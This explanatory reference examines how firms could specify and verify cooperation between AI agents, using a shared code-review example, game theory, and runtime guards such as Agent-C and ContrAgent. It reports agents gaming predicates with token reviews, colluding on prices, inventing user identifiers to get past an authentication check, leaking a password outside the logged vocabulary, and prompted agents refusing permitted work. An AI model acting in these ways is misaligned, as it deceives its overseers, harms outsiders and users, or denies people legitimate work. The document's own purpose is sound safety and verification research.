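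Whether a game counts as a social dilemma can depend on how the group's welfare is calculated. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) define a social dilemma relative to a chosen measure of welfare. Among other conditions, they require welfare to be higher when a player cooperates than when it defects, whatever the others do. The Prisoner's Dilemma meets this condition if welfare is the sum of the payoffs, but not if it is the lowest payoff, a measure based on the philosopher John Rawls's maximin principle. Cooperating with a defector, instead of also defecting, reduces the lowest payoff from 1 to 0.

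Even equal weights mean little unless the payoffs are in comparable units. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes two charitable funds that each have $10,000 to give away. Both value each dollar spent against global warming at 2 units, and each values a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3. If both give to the climate, each gets 40,000 units. If one switches to its own streets, it gets 50,000 and the other gets 20,000, so the total falls by 10,000 and the switch counts as a defection. Doubling all of the first fund's values changes neither its preferences nor its choices, but when it switches, it now gains 20,000 units while the other loses 20,000. The total no longer falls, so the same switch no longer counts as a defection.

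Commenters on the post pressed this objection. One imagined leaving some potatoes at an absent neighbour's house and taking some milk in return. With a market nearby, one could judge the fairness of the exchange by market prices, but on a desert island there would be no way to tell a hard bargain from theft. Turner agreed that comparing payoffs across people is a strong assumption, but replied that the definition is meant only to determine what counts as defection once someone has supplied the weights. The commenter answered that anyone free to choose the weights can excuse anything by claiming to be affected more than others. I think both are right, but about different uses of the definition. It can describe a game that an analyst has already set up, but two firms in a dispute could each use it to defend themselves.

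The same commenter preferred a test that needs no weights: whether a player knowingly chose a move that left everyone worse off than they had to be. Economists call an outcome Pareto optimal if no change could make one player better off without making another worse off. Hammond and colleagues use this idea to define conflict as any outcome short of Pareto optimal among agents whose goals partly differ. But as Turner replied to the commenter, exploiting a cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma usually leads to a Pareto optimal outcome, because any change would leave the exploiter worse off. So although the test would catch mutual defection, it would miss the betrayal that most people mean by defection.

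Firms are better placed than their agents to supply weights and units, because they can count in money and sign contracts. Willis and colleagues study contracts in which each player keeps a share of its own payoff and passes on the rest. These contracts require binding agreements and a currency that all players value equally. With the payoffs used here, if each player keeps less than three quarters of its own payoff, cooperating is the better choice whatever the other player does. A player that keeps three quarters of its own payoff and receives a quarter of its partner's is in effect weighting the two at three to one, the same ratio at which a switch to D stops being a defection. Such a contract would at least record weights that both firms had accepted.

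### Which game the agents are playing

Turner's definition also assumes a known game. Judging one act takes only two comparisons, not a complete table of payoffs, but both compare what the act leads to with what would have happened under the profile. In code review, a careless approval might do no harm or cause a failure months later, and somebody would have to estimate the difference. It is also unclear whether the agents have payoffs of their own. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, doubt that language models have coherent and consistent utilities. The payoffs would therefore have to be those of the firms.

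For games with many steps, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, start with two separate sets of policies, one labelled as cooperation and the other as defection. They then use payoffs to check that the labels fit, so the policies must first be labelled by some other means.

The same behaviour can also count as cooperation in one game but not in another. Two CliqueBots, programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves, both return C when either would have gained by returning D, so they cooperate in the game where the moves are C and D. In the game where the moves are programs, the pair is a Nash equilibrium, so there is no opportunity for defection and, in Turner's sense, no cooperation. A large enough contractual penalty for skipped reviews also removes the opportunity for defection if the payoffs include it, because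 an agent that skips a review loses by doing so. The firms would need to calculate payoffs as they stood before any penalties, transfers or checks, or the terms "cooperation" and "defection" would stop applying as soon as the agreement was enforced.

### Cooperation at someone else's expense

In one of Turner's examples, a spy defects against America by leaking secrets, which benefits the spy and Russia. A commenter observed that such a leak might help Russia and the rest of the world more than it hurts the average American. Whether the spy has defected depends on who is in the group.

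For AI agents, this matters most when their cooperation harms people outside the game. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that firms should usually compete on price, so cooperation between their pricing algorithms is a problem. Suppose two firms face the Prisoner's Dilemma twice, once over code reviews and once over prices. In the pricing game, cooperating means keeping prices high and defecting means undercutting the other firm. The outsiders' payoffs in this table are invented for illustration.

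| The two firms | Firms' payoffs | Library users (reviews) | Customers (prices) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 5 | 0 |
| One defects | 4, 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 0 | 8 |

A predicate that takes only the firms' choices and payoffs has the same inputs in both cases, so it must return the same answer. If the outsiders' payoffs count as much as the firms', the answers differ. Skipping a review lowers the total payoff from 11 to 6, so it is a defection, while undercutting raises the total from 6 to 8, so it is not. With these figures, undercutting is a defection only if a customer's payoff counts for less than half as much as a firm's. A predicate on traces could instead forbid messages about prices, but whoever wrote that rule would already have decided that price agreements harm customers.

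Hammond and colleagues write that collusion has no universal definition but generally means secretive cooperation between two or more parties at the expense of others. They use "AI collusion" more broadly, for any unwanted cooperation between AI systems, partly because it is hard to attribute intent to simple systems. Their examples include German petrol stations, where the spread of price-setting algorithms from 2017 raised margins by 28% in duopolies. A program can check whether cooperation is unwanted only after someone has specified who doesn't want it and why.

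*Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, 2023) defines collusion by payoffs alone, without requiring secrecy or intent. As Rose and colleagues present the definition, there are at least two colluders and at least one victim. A joint policy π′ is weakly collusive relative to another joint policy π if every colluder gets a higher payoff under π′ and every victim gets a lower one. It is strongly collusive if π and π′ are also both Nash equilibria. The definition needs the baseline π, but it doesn't need to weight the players' payoffs because it never adds one player's gain to another's loss.

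In the pricing example, keeping prices high is weakly collusive relative to mutual undercutting, since each firm's payoff rises from 1 to 3 and the customers' payoff falls from 8 to 0. In the review example nobody loses, so there is no collusion. If the firms submit programs, two CliqueBots that keep prices high are strongly collusive relative to two programs that always undercut, because both pairs are equilibria. The mechanism that stabilizes cooperation between programs can therefore also stabilize a cartel.

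Rose and colleagues object that defining cooperation and defection by utilities brings intention back in, and that what matters is harm as outsiders judge it. They argue that the attack on Hugging Face left no agent worse off but harmed the company. This objection is strongest if the utilities are meant to represent the agents' own desires. An analyst could instead add Hugging Face to the game as a player with no moves and assign it a payoff. Rose and colleagues classify every action as either socially beneficial or collusive, and require that the colluding agents have communicated. This avoids utilities, but it brings back two labelled actions, much like C and D, and relies on an outside party to label them.

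Deciding which outsiders to include is also difficult. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) list an open problem they call the boundary problem, which is how to tell beneficial cooperation from harmful collusion. One of their human cases is a cartel of truck makers that the European Commission fined €2.93 billion in 2016 for coordinating prices. In 2025 the Commission fined the delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million for an arrangement that included a promise not to poach each other's employees. A predicate that counted only customers as outsiders would miss the harm such a promise does to workers.

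### What a specification has to fix

Once someone has supplied a finite game, a reference profile and a weighting, checking for defection is simple arithmetic. The resulting predicate also suits the Löb argument, which requires that agent A be able to meet the specification without waiting for agent B. Both of Turner's conditions assume that the other players keep to the profile, so whether A defects depends only on A's act.

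The value of such a proof still depends on which profile is chosen as the baseline. If the baseline is mutual defection, no act in the Prisoner's Dilemma counts as a defection, so two agents could each prove that the other won't defect and then both play D. Under a payoff definition, whether an act is cooperative therefore depends on the baseline and the weighting as well as the act itself. For the date library, the two firms would have to write down what a review should have been, whose losses count and by how much before either agent had anything definite to prove.

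## Sorting rich behaviour into two labels

A specification for code review has to turn a trace of perhaps several hundred events into a yes or a no. Coarse-graining maps many distinct behaviours to one label, and here it labels every trace C or D. In the Löb argument, "outputs C" then becomes "produces a trace that the map labels C". The map can wrongly label uncooperative behaviour C, which is a false acceptance, or cooperative behaviour D, which is a false rejection.

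Judging a team's cooperation only by whether it finished its task risks errors in both directions. Yang, Nourzad and colleagues (2026) point out in *COOP²* that a team of language-model agents can succeed through individual effort with no real cooperation, or cooperate fairly well and still fail because one requirement went unmet.

### Policies sorted into cooperators and defectors

Researchers who train agents in simulated worlds ran into this problem long before language-model agents. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, argue that cooperativeness belongs to policies, not to single actions, and that it comes in degrees. A policy is a rule that gives an agent's next action for whatever the agent observes. They define a sequential social dilemma as a Markov game together with two sets of policies that don't overlap,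 one standing for cooperation and the other for defection. Four average payoffs describe what happens when policies from these sets meet:

- R, for each of two cooperators
- P, for each of two defectors
- S, for a cooperator that meets a defector
- T, for a defector that meets a cooperator

The game is a social dilemma if R is greater than both P and S, 2R is greater than T + S, and players are tempted to defect by greed (T > R), fear (P > S), or both, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

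Leibo and colleagues propose sorting policies by a score, such as how aggressive a policy is, with two thresholds. Policies below the lower threshold count as cooperative, those above the upper one count as defecting, and those in between get no label. This is sensible for research but awkward for a proof, because showing that a policy isn't cooperative doesn't show that it defects.

In their game Gathering, two players collect apples, which grow back after a delay. Each player can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player for a while. Hits earn no reward, but removing the other player leaves the shooter alone with the apples. The researchers measured aggressiveness as the number of shots divided by the time both players were in the game. After 40 million training steps, agents that had learned with scarce apples or long removals fired a lot, and those that had learned with plentiful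 apples or short removals fired less.

In practice, the researchers sorted policies by a simpler rule than their definition. They counted policies trained with plentiful apples and short removals as cooperators, and policies trained with scarce apples and long removals as defectors. They repeatedly drew policies from the two sets, had them play an episode against each other, and averaged the rewards until the four payoffs settled. They call the result an empirical payoff matrix. When the matrix was a social dilemma, it was usually a Prisoner's Dilemma.

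Each label therefore records where a policy was trained. This does little harm in a study of averages, but a firm deciding about one particular partner would want to know more. A policy that learned among scarce apples but rarely fires still counts as a defector. Sorting by shots fired would also cause errors, because it would count a player that fires at empty ground as aggressive and one that takes every apple by getting there first as peaceful.

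The matrix also leaves out how hard each kind of behaviour is to learn. In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey and earn more if both are close by at the capture. Wolfpack can also reduce to a Prisoner's Dilemma, yet when Leibo and colleagues gave the agents larger neural networks, defection rose in Gathering and fell in Wolfpack. Their explanation is that aiming at a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and hunting together is harder than hunting alone. Code review is probably more like Wolfpack, since a careful review takes more skill than a careless one. A weak model might therefore be labelled D only because it lacks the skill to review carefully.

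Language-model agents make behaviour easier to sort, but the resulting labels are not much easier to trust. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) needed cooperators and defectors to check that their two games were social dilemmas, so they ran five copies of GPT-6-Luna and assigned each a role in its prompt. Cooperators were told to care about the whole group and defectors only about their own score, but the defectors' prompt didn't forbid them to help. In OpenCleanup, where apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, a lone cooperator among defectors earned more than a defector did in a group with no cooperators. The label records the instruction an agent received, and an agent told to be selfish may well clean the river because doing so raises its own score.

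In their main experiments, Guo and colleagues assigned the agents no roles and measured how widely each team shared the cleaning. If sᵢ is agent i's share of the cleared tiles, the effective number of cleaners is 1/Σsᵢ². This is 5 when five agents clean equally and 1 when one agent does all the cleaning. In nearly every team the number fell from trial to trial. The drop could reflect free-riding or a division of labour, so the researchers also checked the total amount of cleaning. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B kept both their cleaning and their earnings high. Teams of four other models, including both GPT-6 models, cleaned and earned less.

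Counting cleared tiles can still miss useful work. Dark waste has to be lightened twice, with a different tool each time, before a third tool can clear it. In one trial, a GPT-6-Sol agent recorded seeing one teammate lighten dark waste 4 times, another lighten medium waste 11 times, and a third clear 12 light tiles. Counting only cleared tiles would leave out the first two teammates' work.

### A second dilemma inside the label

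The same thing can happen in the date library, where it is easier to quantify. The figures here are invented. A full review lowers the reviewer's payoff by 4 and raises the payoff of the partner whose change it improves by 10. A token review, in which the reviewer skims the change and approves it, lowers the reviewer's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2. Skipping the review changes neither payoff. Each agent reviews one change by the other, so its payoff is what it gains from the review it receives minus what it loses by the review it gives. The row agent's payoff comes first.

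| | Partner: full | Partner: token | Partner: none |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full** | 6, 6 | −2, 9 | −4, 10 |
| **Token** | 9, −2 | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **None** | 10, −4 | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

The predicate "a review was filed" is attractive because filing is a single event that any log would show and that software around the model can guarantee. If two agents each file a review on finding a proof that the other will file one, they satisfy the premises of the Löb argument, so both file.

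But the predicate gives the label C to both full and token reviews. An agent that switches from a full review to a token one raises its own payoff by 3 and lowers its partner's by 8, whatever the partner does. The four cells for full and token reviews therefore form a Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs 9, 6, 1 and −2. If both agents pursue their own payoffs, both give token reviews and get 1 each, when full reviews would have given them 6 each. The proof is still correct, and it has done some good, because without it the agents might have filed nothing and got 0.

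An empirical payoff matrix wouldn't expose the problem. Suppose a share q of the reviews labelled C are full reviews. Averaging over them gives this matrix:

| | Partner: C | Partner: D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 1 + 5q, 1 + 5q | −(1 + 3q), 2 + 8q |
| **D** | 2 + 8q, −(1 + 3q) | 0, 0 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma for every q from 0 to 1, so the analyst always finds the expected game. If the two firms measure the payoffs while their agents still review conscientiously, with q near 1, they will value mutual cooperation at about 6. Once only the label counts, q drifts towards 0 and that value falls towards 1.

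A definition in words can have the same gap. *Fig* (2026), which describes an automated method for eliciting particular behaviours from agents in games, defines cooperation as "coordinating actions with another agent to achieve a mutually beneficial outcome". It adds that ordinary competent play counts only if it meets the definition. Two agents that agree to exchange token reviews seem to qualify, because both are better off than if neither had filed a review.

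False rejection happens when an agent helps in a way that whoever wrote the predicate didn't anticipate. Suppose agent B finds the fault in agent A's change and corrects it directly, without filing a review, and that this also lowers the helper's payoff by 4 and raises the other agent's by 10. If both agents do this, each gets 6, the best outcome they can reach together, but the predicate labels it mutual defection. If only B helps this way, A's program searches for a proof that B files reviews, finds none, and does nothing in return. B then gets −4 and A gets 10.

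With these figures, false acceptance is the worse of the two errors, as long as the agents know the predicate. An agent that has fixed the bug can also file a token review, and if both agents do this, the extra effort lowers each one's payoff from 6 to 5. False acceptance lowers each payoff by 5 and has no such easy remedy. The difference is probably fairly general, because an agent that wants to cooperate has a reason to earn the label, while an agent that wants to save effort has no reason to give up a label it already has. The remedy fails, though, if the helpful act rules out the event that the predicate requires. Many projects don't let anyone approve their own code, and under such a rule B couldn't both fix the bug and approve the result.

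### Changes that a partner cannot observe

Duclaux and colleagues proved that, under fairly broad conditions, cleverer programs cannot get from token reviews to full ones without a better predicate.

In their general setting, a program receives a signal about its partner and doesn't necessarily read the partner's code. They model this signal as a probability distribution over the programs that the partner might have submitted. A player has undetectable deviations if, for every program the player might submit, every signal that program might receive and every action in the game, some other program takes that action on that signal and gives the partner the same signal as the original program. The theorem concerns pure equilibria, in which neither player picks a program at random. If both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of the pure equilibria between programs are exactly the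 pure Nash equilibria of the original game.

In any equilibrium between programs, one player could replace its program with a lookalike that plays a best reply to the partner's current action. The partner's program would receive the same signal and so act as before. Since the players were in equilibrium, the replacement can't raise the first player's payoff, so that player's old action must already have been a best reply. The same reasoning applies to the partner, so the pair of actions is a Nash equilibrium of the original game. Conversely, for any Nash equilibrium of the original game, the players can submit programs that always take those actions, and neither gains by changing programs.

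In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this leaves only mutual defection. The theorem doesn't apply to CliqueBot and DupocBot because they read the partner's code, and under full transparency no two programs look the same. If only one player has undetectable deviations, that player's action must still be a best reply, but the other player can be held to an action that isn't.

The application to certified reviews is original to this reference. Suppose each program learns only whether its partner is certified. A program is certified if it files a review, full or token, whenever its partner is also certified. The first case is a game that admits only certified programs, so the possible actions are "full" and "token". A player can replace any program with one that gives token reviews, and the partner will still see a certificate. Both players therefore have undetectable deviations, so the theorem applies,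 and in the only pure Nash equilibrium of this smaller game both give token reviews. Better proof search wouldn't change this, because everything provable about the certificate is already known.

If the game also allows programs without a certificate, there are nine programs, since each needs one response to a certified partner and one to an uncertified partner. Checking the cases shows that the pure equilibria have only two outcomes: both players file token reviews, or neither files a review. The certificate supports the token reviews because a player that stops filing loses the certificate, and its partner can then stop too. But it can't support any behaviour more demanding than the minimum needed to earn it.

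A more detailed signal helps only if an agent can't produce the same detail with less work. Reporting the length of each review would add little, because a language model can write three pages about code it has barely read. Duclaux and colleagues mention a similar problem with black-box tests, where a firm knows its partner's agent only from how it handles a set of test changes. The agent can review those carefully and skimp on everything else. They conclude that testing deters this only if the agent can't tell test changes from real ones. In code review, a firm may be able to do this, for instance by planting known faults in otherwise ordinary changes.

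The theorem describes what self-interested players can sustain in a single encounter, but it doesn't predict how actual agents behave. Guo and colleagues also put five different models into one team. In the river game, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning after two of the others had almost stopped, and it earned far less than it did in a team of its own copies. In their other game, where a shared orchard regrows only if enough apples stay on the trees, it stopped holding back once it saw the others strip the trees. An agent may well give full reviews that nobody can verify, but a partner that expects them is relying on the agent's character, because the certificate gives no assurance of them.

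### Tightening the predicate

A stricter predicate, such as "filed a review after opening every changed file", hardly alters the payoffs, because an agent can open a file with one command. The payoffs depend on c, the least effort a passing review can take, measured in payoff units. If that review is still worth only 2 to the partner, two agents that both give it get 2 − c each. As long as c is below 4, that review still takes less effort than a full one.

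Making the predicate stricter can therefore lower both agents' payoffs before it raises them. At c = 1 each agent gets 1. At c = 3 each gets −1, so both would do better to drop the agreement, although neither has any reason to switch to full reviews. The label secures the payoff of 6 only when passing without a real review takes at least as much effort as doing one. The predicate can achieve this without defining a good review, as long as it leaves no easier way to pass.

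Software tests can pass code that is wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model's patch, the change it proposes to the code, counts as correct if it passes hidden tests, so the tests sort every possible patch into pass or fail. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) wrote a formal specification for each problem and proved that a reference fix satisfies it. About a quarter of the Claude Opus 4.8 patches that passed every hidden test were wrong on some other input.

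Giving the model a correct formal specification raised the share of problems it solved from 85.0% to 95.1%. When the model had to write the specification itself, it did no better than with none. Only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit, and the others usually failed because they specified only part of the required behaviour, as "A review was filed" does.

Ma and colleagues test their specifications for both kinds of error. Language-model auditors try to write a faulty program that meets the specification, and look for inputs on which the specification conflicts with the correct code. The two firms could similarly collect token reviews designed to pass and good but unusual reviews, then see which ones the predicate gets wrong. Somebody would still have to say which reviews are good. Ma and colleagues accept that, even for code, nothing can guarantee that a formal specification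 matches what people meant in ordinary language.

Stricter tests also reject more good work. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes SWE-ABS, a project that added tests to the same 500 problems. Its developers found that for 53 problems the new tests depended on particular behaviour of the reference fix, so a correct patch that worked differently could fail. They revised or removed those tests. The revised set still rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed before, about one in five.

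*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) looks for false rejections directly. It flags problems whose tests seem to require something that a reasonable correct fix might not do, loosens only that requirement, and regrades the failed patches. At least 64% of the regraded patches on flagged problems then passed. This figure needs some caution, because 32% also passed when the tests were loosened on unflagged problems, and a patch that passes a looser test isn't necessarily correct.

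Code is easier to check than a review in one respect, because a patch can be run on any number of inputs. A review happens once, for one change, and much of its value depends on whether the reviewer would have noticed a fault if the change had contained one.

### One run, two records

Someone has to decide what goes into the trace. In *Agents as Software*, Barke and Murali (2026) propose specifying agents by a log of events. The event vocabulary is the set of event types the log can contain. Two agents whose logs are the same in that vocabulary satisfy the same specifications, however much they differ otherwise. Choosing the vocabulary therefore coarse-grains the agents' behaviour before anyone writes a predicate.

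Even with a fixed vocabulary, one run may correspond to more than one log. In Barke and Murali's example, the vocabulary has two events, acquiring a resource and releasing it, and the specification forbids anyone to acquire the resource twice without a release in between. An agent acquires the resource and then has a sub-agent, a helper that it starts itself, work on it. The designer of the log can record the parent's release either before the sub-agent begins or after it finishes:

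| Release recorded before the sub-agent begins | Release recorded after the sub-agent finishes |
|---|---|
| Parent acquires | Parent acquires |
| Parent releases | Sub-agent acquires |
| Sub-agent acquires | Sub-agent releases |
| Sub-agent releases | Parent releases |
| **Specification met** | **Specification violated** |

Both logs are reasonable descriptions of the same run. In the left log, the parent has handed over the resource, while in the right log it has kept control and lent the resource out. Barke and Murali conclude that anyone using such logs must carefully define the step from run to log and treat that step as a formal object.

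Delegation would cause the same trouble in the date library. Suppose agent B has a sub-agent read half of the changed files. Whether "agent B opened every changed file" is true depends on which agent the sub-agent's commands are logged under. If agent A's firm logs them under the sub-agent and agent B's firm logs them under B, A's firm can have a valid proof that B broke the agreement while B's firm has a valid proof that B kept it. The sentence that the agents try to prove about each other therefore has to include the logging rule, and both firms have to use the same rule.

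Some harms don't appear in the log. Barke and Murali imagine an agent whose vocabulary covers only reading and sending e-mail. Its specification requires it to answer each message from a certain sender, unless the address doesn't accept replies. The agent reads a message, leaks a password, and sends the answer. It has still met the specification, because leaking a password isn't an event in the vocabulary.

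One remedy they suggest is to reverse the default, so that an agent may do only what the specification explicitly allows. They describe this partly in terms of capability permissions, which limit an agent to certain classes of action. If the e-mail agent may only read and answer messages, a system that enforces this permission can flag the leak even if nobody anticipated password leaks.

Restricting an agent to a list of permitted actions works well when the harm is a separate action that passes through something the firm controls. It doesn't help if the agent puts the password into the text of its answer, because sending an answer is allowed, or with token reviews, where the agent does a permitted thing badly. The list can keep an agent from doing extra harm, but it can't make the agent put in effort, which is most of what the two firms want from each other.

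Forbidding whatever isn't listed also makes false rejections more common. The agent that fixed the bug directly would be blocked unless somebody had foreseen that a reviewer might want to edit the code. For passwords and payments this is acceptable, since a leak can't be undone and a blocked fix can be submitted again later. False rejections are also easier to detect, because a blocked fix leaves a refused command in the log that the firms can use to extend the list, while a leak outside the vocabulary leaves no record for them to examine.

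## Rules over messages and tool calls

A list of permitted actions covers each command separately, but the agreement about the date library also depends on order, since an agent may merge a change only after its partner has approved it. An interface-level specification is a predicate over the whole sequence of an agent's messages and tool calls. The software that runs the model handles every item in that sequence, so it can check each command against the earlier items and block it before it takes effect.

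Rice's theorem gives another reason to check agents at this boundary. It shows that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property, such as never exceeding a refund limit. *Intent-Driven Computing* (McCann, 2026) points out that a single proposed action is a finite piece of data, so a terminating check can decide whether one particular refund exceeds the limit. McCann describes a programming language whose programs can only propose actions, which an interpreter then allows, refuses or refers to a person. Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, has verified that no action takes effect unless the interpreter allows it.

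An interpreter like this could guard a language-model agent. If it blocks every merge that lacks an approval, firm B can prove from the interpreter's code alone that A never merges without one. The Löb argument requires this kind of proof.

### The review agreement in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic adds a few operators to ordinary logic so that formulas can describe sequences of events:

- G p: p holds now and at every later step.
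- F p: p holds now or at some later step.
- X p: p holds at the next step.
- p U q: q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step before that.

An agent's trace is finite, so "later" here means before the trace ends. Suppose the log for one change to the date library records when somebody requests or files a review, when somebody approves, edits or merges the change, and when the deadline passes. The firms might start with two rules.

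**G(request → (¬deadline U review))**
"Whenever someone requests a review, the reviewer files one before the deadline passes."

The rule `(¬merge U approve) ∨ G ¬merge` means that nobody merges the change until the partner approves it, and if the partner never does, nobody ever merges it.

On its own, the merge rule would let an author get a change approved, edit it, and merge the edited version without anyone reviewing it. A further rule prevents this.

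**G(edit → ((¬merge U approve) ∨ G ¬merge))**
"After any edit, nobody merges the change until the partner approves it again."

A program can check such rules by turning them into a finite automaton, a machine that has a fixed number of states and changes state as events arrive. The two merge rules together need three states. The change starts as "not approved", an approval moves it to "approved", and an edit moves it back. A merge while the change is "not approved" moves it to "broken", where it stays.

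Each agent can follow its part of these rules without waiting for the other, as the Löb argument requires. An author can always choose not to merge, and a reviewer can file a review on time whatever the author does.

### From single commands to whole traces

*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a simple rule language of the same name. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. The transfer triggers a rule that checks whether the recipient is outside the user's verified family and, if so, asks the user to confirm. A payment to the user's son Bob goes through at once, while a payment to a new colleague called Bob waits for confirmation. A rule can also stop the agent, run a fixed action or make the model re-examine its plan. In tests, such rules stopped more than 90% of unsafe code executions and added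 only milliseconds of delay.

Agent-C, a system by Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, checks rules about the order of calls. In one test, a customer named Sofia Li asks a shop's agent to return a camera. An agent with a different guardrail opened her order and told her its details without confirming who she was. Agent-C's rule is that before the agent opens an order, it must have looked up a user by e-mail address, and the user it found must own that order. It enforces the rule in five steps:

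1. The model writes a tool call, and Agent-C extracts the tool's name and arguments.
2. Agent-C reads any facts that the rule mentions from the shop's records, such as who owns the order.
3. It adds the proposed call to the trace and translates the trace and the rule into first-order logic, the logic of "for every" and "there exists". The rule becomes "for every time t at which the agent opens an order, there exists an earlier time t′ at which it looked up that order's owner".
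4. A program called an SMT solver determines whether the trace could continue in a way that satisfies the rule. If it could, the call goes ahead.
5. Otherwise Agent-C discards the call. If it has access to the model's word-by-word probabilities, it returns to the start of the call and has the model write a different one, a technique called constrained generation. With commercial models, which don't give that access, it prompts the model again. After a fixed number of failures, it adds an error message to the model's input.

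Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of retail and airline customer-service tasks in which another model plays the customer.

| | Conformance to the rules, without → with Agent-C | Tasks completed within the rules, without → with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% → 100% | 71.8% → 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% → 100% | 66.1% → 70.6% |

Kamath and colleagues also wrote 34 tasks in which the customer tries to get the agent to do something forbidden. In the shop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the harmful actions more than 20% of the time without a guard and never with Agent-C. Perfect conformance is expected, because they prove that every call Agent-C lets through keeps the trace within the rules. The rise in completed tasks is more informative, because it means the agents usually found a permitted way to do what the customer wanted.

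Blocking doesn't always work this well. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), describes another experiment on τ-bench in which a guard stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, partly because they made up user identifiers to get past the authentication check. The result comes from a single study, but Agent-C's rule for Sofia Li has a similar weakness. It requires a look-up that returns the order's owner, and an agent could satisfy the rule by taking the owner's e-mail address from somewhere other than the conversation.

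### Contracts with assumptions

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, September 2026) applies assume-guarantee reasoning to language-model agents. In its system, ContrAgent, a contract consists of two temporal formulas: an assumption about the agent's environment, which includes any other agents, and a guarantee about the agent's behavior. ContrAgent can use the same contract to block commands during a run or to score a recorded trace afterwards.

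They tested it with Gemini 2.5 Flash on customer-service tasks in seven fields, including banking and healthcare. The written procedures permitted some of these tasks and forbade others.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| A second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| Contracts | 90% | 98% |

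The prompted agents and the judging model followed most of the rules but refused much permitted work. The automata blocked only slightly more permitted tasks than a system with no rules did.

A guard can enforce prohibitions more easily than duties, because it can block a merge but can't make a model write a review. If a contract requires a particular next action, ContrAgent sends the agent a message saying so and rejects any other action. In the healthcare tasks, some agents received such a message after a blocked call and didn't try again, though they could have. Firm B can therefore prove that A will never merge without approval, but not that A will review B's changes. The guard could require a review before allowing A to do anything else, but a superficial review would meet that requirement.

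ContrAgent's final score for a recorded trace also has the flaw that Abadi and Lamport found in the obvious form of a conditional promise. It excuses the agent if the assumption fails at any point in the trace. Suppose A's contract assumes that B reviews on time. A merges an unapproved change on Monday, and B responds by ignoring A's requests on Tuesday. The final score excuses A, although A broke the agreement first. A live guard would have blocked Monday's merge, and replaying the trace step by step would show the order of events. Two firms that rely on recorded traces should use Abadi and Lamport's stronger form of the promise.

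### Checking a protocol before anyone runs it

Cooperation can fail even when no agent issues a forbidden command. In an earlier example, each firm's merge waited for the other's, and both waited forever. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for such deadlocks before the agents start. A language model reads a description of the task and lists the agents, the resources they share and the channels they can send messages on. It then writes each agent's part as a short program, which other software translates into TLA+, a language for describing concurrent systems. Where an agent has a choice, such as approving a change or asking for revisions, the program includes both branches.

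A tool called a model checker then explores every choice and every order in which the agents could act, within set limits on the number of waiting messages. If it reaches a state in which no agent can act, it outputs the steps that led there, and the language model uses them to repair the protocol. Of 48 protocols, 30 passed on the first attempt and the rest passed within four repairs.

In the runs that followed, each agent had its part of the protocol in its prompt, and a monitor rejected any use of undeclared channels or resources. With GPT-5 mini, these agents met every objective in 81.5% of runs, compared with 29.3% for agents with only a shared chat room. On 15 tasks for which Xia and colleagues had protocols from before and after the repairs, the repaired ones reduced the share of runs that got stuck from 31.1% to 14.1%. In a stricter setup, a mediator handled all messages and shared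 resources for the agents. Only 4.5% of those runs got stuck, but only 44.7% met every objective, because the agents couldn't adapt when a tool failed.

Xia and colleagues don't check the quality of the work or whether the agents ever finish. They regard a reviewer that keeps rejecting a change as valid business logic, so requiring every protocol to finish would rule out correct ones. That makes sense for agents on one team, but a firm's agent might keep rejecting changes to delay a competitor's feature, and a protocol that allows this would still pass.

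### Rules that protect the other party

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) presents rules for agents that bargain over A2A, a protocol that Google introduced for messages between agents. For example, each offer must carry the next turn number, and neither side may move the deadline once it is set. A program between the two agents checks each message and returns it to the sender if it breaks a rule. The program also flags messages that are legal but suspicious, such as an offer that is worse for the sender than its last one.

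In one test, two agents divide 100 units each of two goods. One agent values the first good twice as highly as the second, and the other has the opposite preference. Giving each agent all of its preferred good yields a total value of 400, compared with 300 for splitting both goods equally. With a fixed message format, two small Llama models reached a deal in every trial. Enforcing the rules as well raised the average value of the deals from 76% to 78% of the maximum for one model and left it at about 83% for the other. The rules keep the procedure orderly, but the agents still have to find a good deal themselves.

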